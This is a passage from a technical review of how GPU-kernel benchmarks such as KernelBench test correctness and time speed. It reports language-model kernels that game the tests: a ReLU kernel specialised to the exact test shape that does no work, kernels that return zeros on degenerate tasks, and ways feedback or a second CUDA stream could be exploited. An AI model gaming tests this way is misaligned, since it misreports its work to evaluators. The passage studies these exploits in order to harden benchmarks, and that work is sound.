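The gap also reflects the reference's order of addition, not the candidate's. A simple loop can accumulate more rounding error than a library routine that adds in blocks, and the factor of 4 may not cover the difference. Li and colleagues describe their settings as an acceptance policy, not a statistical bound on the error.

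### Measuring kernels that are known to be correct

Sarkar sets the tolerance from the errors of correct kernels. For each combination of operation and number format, Sarkar runs a correct kernel on many inputs and records its largest error relative to an fp64 reference on each input. The new atol is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. Sarkar then applies it to other kernels for the same operation.

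The calibrated tolerances were much smaller than those Sarkar had chosen by hand. For fp16 attention, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. For fp32 matrix multiplication it fell by a factor of 55, and for fp32 layer normalization by a factor of 7.

| | Hand-picked tolerance | Calibrated tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of faulty kernels that failed the test | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
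| Runs of correct kernels that failed the test | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

Much of the improvement was in detecting softmax kernels that handled the end of a row incorrectly. For one of them, the detection rate in fp16 rose from 28% to 66%. The rate stayed at 96% for an fp16 kernel for GELU, a common activation function. That kernel left out a factor of one half, so its errors were already far above the old tolerance on most inputs.

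The remaining 17.6% of faulty runs passed even with a smaller tolerance, in some cases thousands of times smaller. In Sarkar (2026), *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, the same softmax fault appears only when the row length doesn't fit the kernel's block size. On other lengths, the output is correct, so no tolerance can reveal the fault and the tests need better inputs.

Sarkar's figures probably overstate how well the method works. Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels and ran everything on one type of GPU. Sarkar did not set aside separate runs of the correct kernels to check the calibrated tolerances, so the false-alarm rate on new inputs could be higher than 1.1%. The method also uses only an absolute tolerance, although normal errors grow with the size of the output.

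Calibration also needs a correct kernel for every operation. Shah and Shrestha point out that their bound can be calculated even for an operation the tester has never seen. Li and colleagues' method falls between the two, because it needs only a reference that can run in fp64. When a benchmark already includes a PyTorch reference for each task, running it in fp64 is usually easier than finding a second, trusted kernel.

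None of these methods fully solves the problem for long chains of operations. Yoo and colleagues note that a later step can shrink an earlier step's error until it falls within the tolerance. Their system splits a large task into smaller ones and checks each separately, so each can have a tolerance suited to its operation. This works only if the candidate has the same parts. A kernel that fuses several steps doesn't write out the intermediate results the check needs.

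### What a tighter tolerance costs

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a benchmark's results depend on this choice. They had seven language models write five kernels for each KernelBench task and scored the answers with tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001. A model solved a task if at least one of its five kernels passed. The average speedup covers only the tasks a model solved and uses its fastest correct kernel for each. These are the results for Level 1, the tasks with a single operation:

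| Model | Solved at 0.001 | Solved at 0.0001 | Average speedup at 0.001 | Average speedup at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

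With the stricter tolerance, GPT-5.5 solved 16 fewer tasks, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 (slower than PyTorch) to 1.25 (faster), although the kernels were the same. Zhang and colleagues explain that the stricter test removed many tasks with long sums, such as softmax and normalization. The models' kernels for these tasks tended to be slow, so excluding them raised the average.

The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.7's code was slower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.6's at a tolerance of 0.001, but faster at 0.0001. Level 2 results changed much less. GPT-5.5's share of tasks solved correctly fell from 99% to 96.9%, and its average speedup fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

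Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for kernels that add numbers in a different order from the reference. They estimate a rounding error of about 0.00012 for a sum of a million terms, and up to 0.0006 for a task that chains several such steps. The first estimate is probably twice as high as it should be, because they say they use 2⁻²⁴ but use the value of 2⁻²³ in the calculation. With the correct value, the error for a single sum would be about 0.00006, which could still pass.

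The estimate also leaves out the size of the terms, and it does not show that all the rejected kernels were correct. Some could have had small faults that the looser tolerance had hidden. Comparing each rejected kernel with an fp64 result would help to separate the correct kernels from the faulty ones, because a correct kernel should be about as close to that result as PyTorch's fp32 version is.

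A loose tolerance also lets a candidate gain speed by using a less precise number format. Many NVIDIA GPUs can multiply fp32 matrices in a mode called TF32, which is faster but keeps fewer digits. Yoo and colleagues turned it off for both PyTorch and the candidates because it affected which kernels passed at a tolerance of 0.0001. KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 gives candidates much more room to gain speed this way.

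### What accepted errors do inside a real model

People who use a kernel in a neural network mainly care whether the network still gives good answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*. They put 1,160 published kernels from CUDA-L1 and the KernelBench leaderboard into 13 real models, using three levels of numerical precision. Each of the 2,739 evaluations replaced the model's usual kernel with a generated one.

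In 55.28% of these evaluations, at least one of the model's outputs changed, but the effect on accuracy was usually small. In 11 evaluations, about 0.4% of the total, accuracy dropped by more than 50%. In the worst case, Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model from Google, fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers to most questions.

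The 55.28% figure is not an error rate, because a changed answer may be just as good as the original. This fits with the small changes in accuracy. A language model chooses each word by comparing scores, and when two scores are almost equal, a harmless rounding difference can change which one is higher. A correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order could therefore change an output too.

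The 11 large drops are more worrying, but a loose tolerance may not be the cause. In a real model, a kernel can receive inputs of a different size or shape from the benchmark's. A kernel with a serious fault on such inputs could pass the benchmark with almost no error and still ruin a model's output. A stricter tolerance would catch the fault only if the test inputs triggered it.

To isolate the effect of numerical error, Wang and colleagues ran another 6,928 evaluations in which they added controlled disturbances to the results of individual operations. The effect depended on the numerical precision, the operation and the set of questions. For example, when they ran the language model Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in fp16, a disturbance after a normalization step that follows attention changed the output for 73.6% of the inputs. A disturbance of the same magnitude at the final operation, which produces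 the scores for the next word, changed no outputs.

The position of the two operations may explain much of this difference. An error in the normalization step passes through all the later layers, which can amplify it, while an error in the final scores matters only if it changes which word scores highest. Engineers can use a tolerance based on rounding to check whether a kernel is as accurate as its number format permits, but to find out how much accuracy a model needs at that point, they also have to run the whole model with the new kernel and evaluate its answers.

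## Which tasks and inputs can expose a wrong program?

Comparing a program's output with the reference output reveals a fault only if the fault changes the output on one of the test inputs, however strict the tolerance. KernelBench uses five random inputs per task, all of the same shape.

### Why five inputs seemed enough

Ouyang and colleagues based that number on testing 100 generated kernels with 5 random inputs and with 100. Fifty kernels matched the reference every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, 4 returned the wrong shape, 10 crashed and 17 did not compile. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so testing with 100 inputs gave the same verdicts as testing with 5.

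This result makes sense for ordinary mistakes, because a kernel that leaves out a term or reads the wrong row is wrong on almost any input. Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects 1 in 100 random inputs, testing five inputs misses it 95% of the time, and testing 100 still misses it 37% of the time. The sample was also small. Even if 1 in 20 passing kernels were only partly correct, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

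A bigger problem is that nobody had optimised those 100 kernels against the test. Search and training select the programs that pass, including any whose faults the inputs can't expose. KernelBench's prompt also contains the function that generates the inputs, which reveals what kind of values the kernel will receive.

Testing with more inputs of the same kind helps very little. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested 838 CUDA kernels that other projects had released. It rejected 177 kernels with five random inputs and 179 with 32 random inputs. With 32 inputs that had boundary values, such as zeros and very large numbers, it rejected 309.

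*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) explains why repeating a test can fail to expose a wrong program. It examines KernelBench tasks whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves these inputs unchanged, and a kernel that omits it always passes. These inputs also hide a common error in softmax, which computes the exponential of each number. In fp32 the exponential overflows for numbers above about 88, so a kernel should first subtract the largest number in the row. A kernel without this step works on inputs between 0 and 1 but fails on a row that contains 100.

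### Tasks that cannot tell right from wrong

For some tasks, the standard inputs reveal almost nothing about the candidate program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, screened KernelBench before using it and removed 45 of the 250 tasks, according to its paper *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later gave the number as 43.

METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a kernel that returns zeros would pass them under KernelBench's original tolerance. It also removed tasks whose outputs hardly changed with the random seed, because a candidate could store one answer and return it every time. The mean of a softmax is an extreme case, since each row of n numbers adds up to 1 and its mean is always 1/n. Averages over large random tensors are a milder case, since they are almost equal for every seed. A third filter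 removed tasks whose outputs were nearly the same along a whole axis, which makes them unrealistically easy to speed up. METR was able to keep some tasks by varying the model's weights or the spread of the inputs.

In version 0.1, the Stanford lab that maintains KernelBench repaired tasks where possible and replaced them only where it was not. On Level 1, it corrected loss functions whose outputs were almost zero and replaced two tasks. On Level 2, it reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax after a global mean, which always produced ones. On Level 3, it changed recurrent networks so that they no longer carried hidden state from one call to the next. Because similar operations occur in real models, the lab kept some of the tasks that METR had flagged.

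Zhang and colleagues ran every reference with three random seeds on each of four kinds of input and found three remaining Level 2 tasks that always return zero. One of them sets all positive numbers to zero and then sets all negative numbers to zero. For all three tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that skip the computation and return zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. No test input can expose these kernels because zero is the correct output, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the tasks.

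Du and colleagues found two Level 3 tasks with the opposite problem. A correct program can fail the test, so a candidate's score on either task is noise. In one task, a sequence-processing network, the outputs reach 10²⁰, and the fp32 reference differs from its fp64 version by more than the tolerance at 352 positions. In the other, an image network, the two versions differ by up to 0.74.

### Hidden tests and the ReLU that did nothing

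Version 0.1 of KernelBench also added a function that draws test values from several distributions, including some with only positive numbers and some with more extreme values. The function is optional, so ordinary scores don't reflect it.

Zhang and colleagues' KernelBench-Verified requires each kernel to pass four *hidden tests*, whose inputs the model doesn't see when it writes the kernel. To vary the inputs, each test multiplies the task's normal inputs by a constant.

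| Multiply inputs by | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary errors |
| 3 | Overflow and rounding errors with larger numbers |
| 0.01 | Underflow and division by very small numbers |
| −1 | Code that works only for positive numbers |

The clearest case is a ReLU kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote. The task applies ReLU to a tensor with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. If the input has exactly that shape, the generated code returns it unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers. The code does no arithmetic and moves no data, so the harness reported a 374x speedup. On negated inputs, where every output should be zero, its error was as large as 1.0.

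For any other shape, the code calls a real ReLU kernel. Zhang and colleagues see this as deliberate exploitation of the test. Intent can't be proved from the code, but an accidental error is unlikely because the code matches the test's dimensions exactly.

The hidden tests also catch unintentional mistakes. Another GPT-5.5 kernel normalises groups of numbers and computes each group's variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This needs only one pass over the data, but the subtraction loses most of the correct digits when the two quantities are almost equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but 0.236 on tripled inputs and 0.089 on inputs scaled by 0.01.

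On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Of these tasks, 26 were on Level 1. Besides adding hidden tests, KernelBench-Verified uses a tighter tolerance than KernelBench. Du and colleagues rebuilt its checks and ran them on thousands of deliberately broken kernels. These checks caught a further 8.5% of the faults compared with KernelBench's original check. The extra inputs accounted for 4.0 percentage points of the gain and the tighter tolerance for 4.5.

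Testing a program with every input value multiplied by the same constant misses many faults. One task combines a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions with a list of labels, each +1 or −1, and averages the result. The reference applies one label to each column, but a kernel from Kimi K2.6 applied one to each row. The two results were almost equal because the average covers about a billion random entries from the same distribution, so the kernel passed all four tests. Inputs whose rows differed greatly in magnitude would have exposed the fault.

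### Should tests vary the shape?

The hidden tests keep each task's original shape, and Zhang and colleagues defend this choice. Programmers often write a GPU kernel for one size. One of GPT-5.5's kernels has a loop that runs 64 times, once for each channel in the task. Because the compiler knows this number in advance, it can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the chip's fastest storage. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It would fail a test with 128 channels, even though the task permits the optimisation.

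Varying the shape would not have caught the ReLU shortcut either, since that code switches to a correct kernel whenever the shape changes.

Testing with varied input shapes can expose faults that one convenient size hides. Sarkar's *Correctness Illusion* study describes a softmax kernel that processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two. When a row is shorter than the block, the kernel should fill the spare positions with minus infinity so that their exponentials are zero. It fills them with zero instead, so each one adds 1 to the total. Shah and Shrestha also list breaking on a new shape among the faults that a fixed-shape test can miss.

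In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini write additional tests for KernelBench, checked those tests by hand, and concluded that the benchmark overestimates the correctness of Level 1 kernels by 31%. The gaps they identify include inputs with different shapes and memory layouts. For instance, a transposed matrix can keep its numbers in their original order in memory, and a kernel written for the usual order will then read the wrong numbers.

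The 31% figure depends on what the kernels were supposed to do. Ouyang and colleagues designed each task to specify the exact input sizes a kernel must handle, because the best kernel depends on the size. A kernel that fails on another size therefore doesn't violate the task. METR notes that fixed shapes match some real uses but not others. A harness can handle both cases if each task states which shapes the kernel must support and the tests cover all of them. A specialised kernel should still reject any other shape, because otherwise it can silently return wrong results, as the kernel with the 64-step loop would if it were given 128 channels and ignored half of them.

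### Testing with known faults

Researchers can measure how well a test suite catches errors by running it on programs they know to be wrong. Sarkar's study used 15 correct small kernels and 9 that contained typical copying errors, such as a missing square root. Sarkar ran them about 1,440 times on randomly generated inputs, a method called *fuzzing*, and compared the outputs with an fp64 reference. The row lengths included awkward values such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. The test caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, the test again classified every kernel correctly on five types of GPU.

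Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels and acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't measure how often language models make such errors. The result is also weaker evidence against KernelBench than the perfect score suggests. For an input of 1, the GELU kernel that leaves out a factor of one half returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error that even a tolerance of 0.01 would catch. When Li and colleagues adapted the extended set for *KernelMutate*, all eleven of their testing methods, including one that used only five random inputs, caught all ten faults.

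Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, separates the effect of shapes from that of values. Each row of this table covers 80 runs of faulty kernels and 128 runs of correct ones:

| Test inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed row lengths | 71% | 0% |
| Row lengths of 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Some entries replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
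| Extreme values | 99% | 94% |

Tests with regular row lengths never caught either of the two faulty softmax kernels, while tests with short rows caught one in 100% of runs and the other in 62%. Tests with extreme values had the best detection rates, but they also rejected almost every correct kernel (last column), because Sarkar's checker counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference also returned NaN.

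Du and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using *mutation analysis*, in which a program makes small changes to correct code and the tester counts how many the tests detect. They created 10,303 altered versions of CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks. Some did not compile, and others behaved exactly like the original, so the analysis counts only the 7,384 versions that failed on at least one input the original passed.

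KernelBench's five inputs, with the original tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of these faults. The rate depended on the type of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties resolved the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | A check for the end of the array removed | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
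| Precision | A running total kept in fp16 | 78.6% |

The last row mostly results from the tolerance. Many of the precision faults round a value to fp16 before storing it, which changes numbers of ordinary size by at most about 0.05%, and a relative tolerance of 1% permits that by design. The failure to catch boundary faults is more serious. The benchmark's sizes usually divide evenly into the kernel's blocks, and when they do, the code for leftover elements never runs.

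Harsher inputs can make a correct kernel fail, because rounding errors can exceed the allowed error when positive and negative terms cancel. Du and colleagues found that this happened for sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs when they scaled the inputs by about 300. They also rebuilt a fuzzer like Sarkar's from its published description, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Every new test input therefore needs to be tried on a kernel known to be correct.

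Choosing inputs well matters more than adding more of them. For each task, Du and colleagues picked the inputs from their pool of valid ones that together exposed the most faults. Two inputs per task caught 98.0% of the faults, while KernelBench's five caught 83.1%. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, two inputs still caught 94.8%. A good pair is usually an ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The ordinary input is necessary because a kernel that reads the wrong position in a tensor of mostly zeros will usually find another zero.

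A language model also wrote test inputs for 1,154 faults that the standard inputs had missed. Given only a warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model wrote inputs that caught 42.9% of these faults. Given a description of the common types of fault and the safe range of values, it caught 61.0%, although it had more attempts. It caught slightly fewer, 57.3%, when shown the code of ten actual faults, because its inputs fitted those ten too closely.

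Testing a whole network can miss faults because later layers may cancel an early error. In VGG-19, an image classifier with a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the altered versions passed the standard test. In ResNet-18, which normalises its values repeatedly, only 11% did. These percentages may include harmless alterations.

*KernelMutate* found a similar miss rate with its own set of faults. Testing with five random inputs missed 77 (12.5%) of the 616 altered kernels that Li and colleagues could show behaved differently from the original. Specially structured values exposed 69 of those 77, while additional random inputs exposed only 5. Li and colleagues could not establish whether the changes to another 450 kernels affected their behavior.

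Planted faults may differ from those in real generated code, so Li and colleagues also ran their full test suite on the 548 released kernels that had passed five random inputs. Of these, 136 failed in fp32. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit inputs. In nearly all of those cases the kernel would not run, and there was usually no evidence that its developers had promised 16-bit support. Not all of the 136 are clear bugs either, because the study treats every finite number as a valid input. One candidate called a version of ReLU that overwrites its own input. Its output was right, but it altered data that another part of a program might still need. Tests can detect this fault only if the input includes negative numbers, because ReLU leaves other values unchanged.

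Some faults appear only when several input values have a precise relationship, which random numbers and lists of extreme values are unlikely to produce. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) presents a tool that reverses the usual test by checking a single position in the output for all possible inputs. The tool found faults in 600 of 6,988 AI-written CUDA kernels that had passed a comparison with the reference.

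### How feedback reveals the hidden tests

Hidden tests work only while the model has little information about them. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no feedback. They warn that in a search over several turns, if feedback shows which test failed, the model could write code to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault.

The ReLU shortcut shows how this could happen. Suppose the harness reports a failure on negated inputs. The model could change its code to check a single number in the input, then return the whole input if that number is positive and zeros if it is negative. This code would pass all four hidden tests, because each contains either no negative numbers or no positive ones, but it would fail on any ordinary mix of positive and negative numbers.

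Reporting only a pass or a failure reveals less about the hidden tests, but a long search can still exploit it. If the search discards every candidate that fails those tests and builds on the rest, it is optimising against them even though the model never sees them. A harness can avoid this by using one set of inputs during the search and keeping another for the final candidate. If results on the second set influence further search, that set is no longer hidden.

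A fixed set also becomes less useful over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate the four transformations they published. They suggest having a language model read each finished kernel, identify its assumptions, and write inputs that break them. Those inputs would need checking too, because in Du and colleagues' experiments, about 6% of the test suites that a model wrote from a description of common faults rejected a correct kernel.

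## How is running time measured?

Once a candidate passes the correctness tests, the harness times both it and the reference. Timing is harder for GPU code than for CPU code because the timing program runs on the CPU while the work being measured runs on the GPU.

### Timing work on another chip

The CPU doesn't wait for a kernel to finish after adding it to the GPU's queue, so a program that reads the CPU's clock just before and after the call measures only how long the queueing took. An example from HackerNoon timed matrix multiplication this way for shapes of 16 × 32 and 4,096 × 8,192. The two times were almost the same, and in one run the larger multiplication appeared faster.

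To avoid this, the program has to *synchronise*, which means making the CPU wait until the GPU has finished everything in its queue. In PyTorch, `torch.cuda.synchronize()` does this. The measured time then includes the GPU's work, but also the time the CPU spent preparing the launch.

Most harnesses use CUDA events, markers that the program puts in a stream (a queue of GPU work) before and after the kernel. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. The CPU still has to synchronise before it reads the two times, because the GPU may not have reached the second marker yet. The markers time only the work in their own stream, so candidates could evade KernelBench's original timer by moving their work to another stream.

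### A timing protocol

The harness must first have exclusive use of the GPU, since any other program would compete for its cores and memory. Ouyang and colleagues made sure no other CUDA process was running when they timed a kernel.

The harness next does warm-up runs, which it discards. The first call to an operation often includes one-off work such as loading library code. Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* reproduces a tutorial example in which the first call to a batched matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds and the next took 22.4. Timing only the first call would have overstated the running time more than a hundredfold.

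Repeated runs can also distort the measurement, because the GPU keeps recently used data in its L2 cache, which is much faster than main memory. *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement* explains that a benchmark that uses the same input every time may read it from the cache, while a real application with new inputs would have to fetch them from main memory. The harness can prevent this by clearing the cache before each run. However, clearing the cache isn't always more realistic. In a neural network, a kernel's input may still be in the cache because the previous kernel just wrote it.

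In the release notes for *ThunderKittens 2.0*, a library of tools for writing GPU kernels, Sul and Ré (2026) report that clearing the cache explicitly made measured times noticeably longer, even with CUDA events. They instead rotate through several sets of inputs, so that each set pushes the previous one out of the cache. If one set takes up less than three times the size of the cache, their code adds sets until their total size exceeds that threshold. On NVIDIA's B200, which has a cache of about 128 megabytes, KernelBench's matrix multiplication would need two sets, and a task with 32 megabytes of inputs would need 13.

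| | KernelBench, 2025 | Sul and Ré, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up runs | 3 | 500 |
| Timed runs | 100 | 100, launched back to back |
| CUDA events | Times each run | One pair around all 100 runs |
| Cache | Not specified | Rotating sets of inputs |
| Pause between kernels | Not specified | Half a second |
| Result | Mean | Mean |

With KernelBench's settings, the standard deviation of the 100 measured times was consistently below 3% of their mean. Sul and Ré use many more warm-up runs so that the GPU's power use settles before timing starts.

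The harness can summarise the runs with a mean or a median. If 99 runs take 1 millisecond each and another program slows the last to 10 milliseconds, the mean is 1.09 milliseconds and the median is 1. The median is safer when the kernel didn't cause the delay. But if the kernel itself is occasionally slow, the median hides delays that its users will experience. Timing all the runs with a single pair of events gives only their mean, so it can't show whether one run was unusually slow.

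### When launching a kernel takes longer than running it

Every kernel launch has an overhead that doesn't depend on how much work the kernel does. In NVIDIA's *Best practices when benchmarking CUDA applications*, launching an empty kernel took 2.7 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 16%. Calling the kernel through PyTorch adds more overhead. Timing with CUDA events doesn't remove it, because if the GPU reaches the first event before the next kernel is queued, the wait counts as running time.

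Suppose the fixed overhead is 10 microseconds, and one kernel needs 4 microseconds for its work while another needs 2. The harness measures 14 and 12 microseconds, a speedup of 1.17 instead of 2. If both kernels had a thousand times as much work, it would measure 4.01 and 2.01 milliseconds, and the speedup would be almost exactly 2.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench's original Level 1 and Level 2 tasks ran in microseconds on NVIDIA's H100, so the time needed to launch a kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. In version 0.1, the lab changed the problem sizes so that each task on these levels would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

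| Task | Original time (ms) | New time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.013 | 6.97 |
| Sum of a tensor's entries | 0.0148 | 5.41 |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 | 8.47 |
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 | 3.81 |

Speedups from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for a task with the same name. The larger tasks test the kernel's own code better, but they are less informative about programs that launch many small kernels. In those programs, launch overhead is a real part of the running time, and a fused kernel that replaces five others saves four launches. On a 7-millisecond task, that saving is too small to notice.

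The time needed to launch a kernel can also change between timing the reference and timing the candidate. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano describes a harness at Wafer that timed the reference, compiled the candidate and then timed the candidate. Compilation took about 30 seconds, during which the operating system moved the Python process to another CPU core. The new core's cache didn't contain the data needed to launch kernels, so the first launches were slow. In one test without warm-up runs, the candidate took 36.07 microseconds after such a move and 19.34 when Arellano kept the process on the same core. After 100 warm-up runs, both times were about 18.5.

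This fault makes a legitimate candidate look slower than it is. In another of Arellano's tests, the reference took 16.39 microseconds, and the candidate's speedup was 0.69 with no warm-up runs and 0.89 with ten. Wafer's harness already used 500 warm-up runs, enough to avoid the problem, but the company now also pins the process to one core during compilation. Arellano didn't test three warm-up runs, the number in KernelBench's original settings.

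### Clock speed and power

A GPU also changes its clock speed while the harness is timing it. *Benchmarking with Vulkan, or the curse of variable GPU clock rates* (2026) describes a graphics card that idles at 300 MHz, far below its normal working speed. Under heavy load, a GPU slows down if it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. Two runs of the same kernel can therefore take different times depending on what the GPU was doing just before.

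The numbers in the input also affect the speed. Matrix-multiplication kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library always seemed to beat Sul and Ré's by 100 to 150 trillion operations per second. They were timing the CUTLASS kernels with the library's own profiler, which rounds the inputs to whole numbers by default. With such inputs, fewer bits in the chip switch between 0 and 1, so the chip draws less power and is less likely to slow its clock. Sul and Ré now give every kernel identical random inputs. They estimate that choices like this one, along with how the harness places its events and handles the cache, can change a result by up to 10%.

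Locking the GPU's clock at a fixed speed reduces variation in running time. *Notes on Infrastructure for Kernel Agents* (Zhang, 2026) recommends this for harnesses that score machine-written kernels, and suggests repeating a measurement if the times vary too much. NVIDIA provides commands for locking the clock, but they need administrator rights, which users of a shared machine may not have.

Locking the clock speed makes comparisons more consistent, but *Limit clock speed and memory speed on an Nvidia GPU* points out that a benchmark with a varying clock can be more realistic. A kernel that uses a lot of power may be faster than the alternatives at a low fixed speed, then lose some of that lead in production because it makes the chip slow down. Someone choosing a kernel for production would want to time it with the clock locked and unlocked.

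### Re-timing every claimed speedup

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested how well reported speedups hold up. They had several language models write bf16 kernels for the first 60 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench. Four tasks had outputs so small that a kernel returning zeros would pass, so they excluded those from the results. They then ran every kernel with a claimed speedup again in its own process and applied four criteria:

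- The total error had to be below 2% of the size of the whole output, and the largest single error below 5% of the largest output value. Both limits shrink with the output, so zeros can't pass.
- The kernel had to fill in about as much of the output as the reference does.
- The output had to have any property that the operation guarantees. For example, each row of a softmax must sum to 1.
- The kernel had to be faster than PyTorch in a new timing, with both measured in the same process. This used 5 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, with the cache cleared.

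The first three criteria expose two incorrect kernels that KernelBench's own check accepted. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows of 393,216, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days, with a measured speedup of 1.741x. The other wrote only 0.3% of the output and had a measured speedup of 283x.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced 22 kernels that met all four criteria. Their median speedup was 1.235 and the highest was 3.057. Three more kernels initially appeared faster than PyTorch but lost their speedups in the new timing. The exact failure rate is unclear because the paper's success rate before verification also works out to 22 kernels.

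Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the three failures that a harness's single measurements tend to be optimistic. However, they re-timed only the kernels that had appeared to be faster. Some of those will have appeared faster by chance, so some speedups should disappear on re-timing even if the harness is equally likely to err in either direction. Likewise, a few kernels that were really faster may have appeared slower the first time and so were not re-timed.

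Re-timing can also give misleading results. Agarwal and colleagues used their own timing loop, which synchronised and then paused between runs. The GPU's clock slowed down during the pauses, and they withdrew a speedup that was real. A slower clock can change the ratio between two programs' times because it delays a kernel that spends its time on arithmetic more than one that mostly waits for data from memory. The researchers now recommend using the benchmark's own timing function.

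This was one of ten measurement errors they found in their own work. In another, they forgot to reset the random seed before building each model, so the candidate and the reference had different weights, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. They found four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel they knew to be good through the whole process. This check is especially useful for catching errors that hide real speedups, because people are unlikely to investigate a candidate that looks slow.

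### Timing the reference against itself

An *A/A test* checks the measurement by timing two copies of the same program as if they were different. The correct speedup is exactly 1, so any other result is measurement error.

Li and colleagues run this test on the reference for each task. After 10 warm-up runs, they time each copy 60 times in three batches, alternating between the orders ABBA and BAAB. These orders cancel out gradual changes. For example, if each measurement took 1% longer than the one before because the chip was warming up, the order AABB would make the second copy appear 2% slower. In the order ABBA, the first copy is timed first and last and the second copy is timed in between, so their averages would be equal.

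The audit reports a candidate's speedup only if the A/A test, which times two copies of the candidate's reference, meets four conditions. The standard deviation of each copy's times must be at most 5% of the mean, and the times within a batch must not shift by more than 5%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two copies' times must include 1 and be no wider than 0.1.

Of 577 candidates with test results, 394 didn't meet these conditions, so Li and colleagues withheld their speedups. In 285 cases, the reference's times varied too much. In 82, the interval didn't include 1, meaning the test found a difference between two identical programs. The other 27 failed for other reasons. The machine was shared and its clock was unlocked, but the study can't separate the effects of this setup from those of the kernels.

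Short kernels did much worse:

| Reference time | Passed the A/A test |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5 ms | 63 of 362 (17%) |
| 0.5 to 2 ms | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| 2 to 10 ms | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| 10 ms or more | 34 of 66 (52%) |

These figures support the Stanford lab's decision to enlarge its tasks. But longer tasks alone don't seem to be enough, since almost half the references that took 10 milliseconds or more still failed.

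A failed A/A test means that the machine could not measure the speedup reliably at that time, not that the candidate is slow or that its developers exaggerated. A passed test can still miss faults that affect both copies equally. For example, if the inputs stay in the cache for both copies, the ratio will still be 1.

### How much a gain of a few percent means

Averaging repeated runs makes random error small. If individual times vary by 3% and the errors are independent, the average of 100 runs has an error of about 0.3%, and the ratio of two such averages has an error of about 0.4%. A measured gain of 2% would be well outside that error.

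But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every run of a program in the same way, such as a lower clock speed while the harness times one of the two programs. The 10% that Sul and Ré attribute to benchmark design is an error of this kind, so more runs would not reduce it. Li and colleagues' A/A test can also pass when the interval for two identical programs runs from 0.95 to 1.05. The median measured speedup was 1.094 among 132 candidates from two large collections whose references passed the test, so many of the gains were about as large as the uncertainty the test allows.

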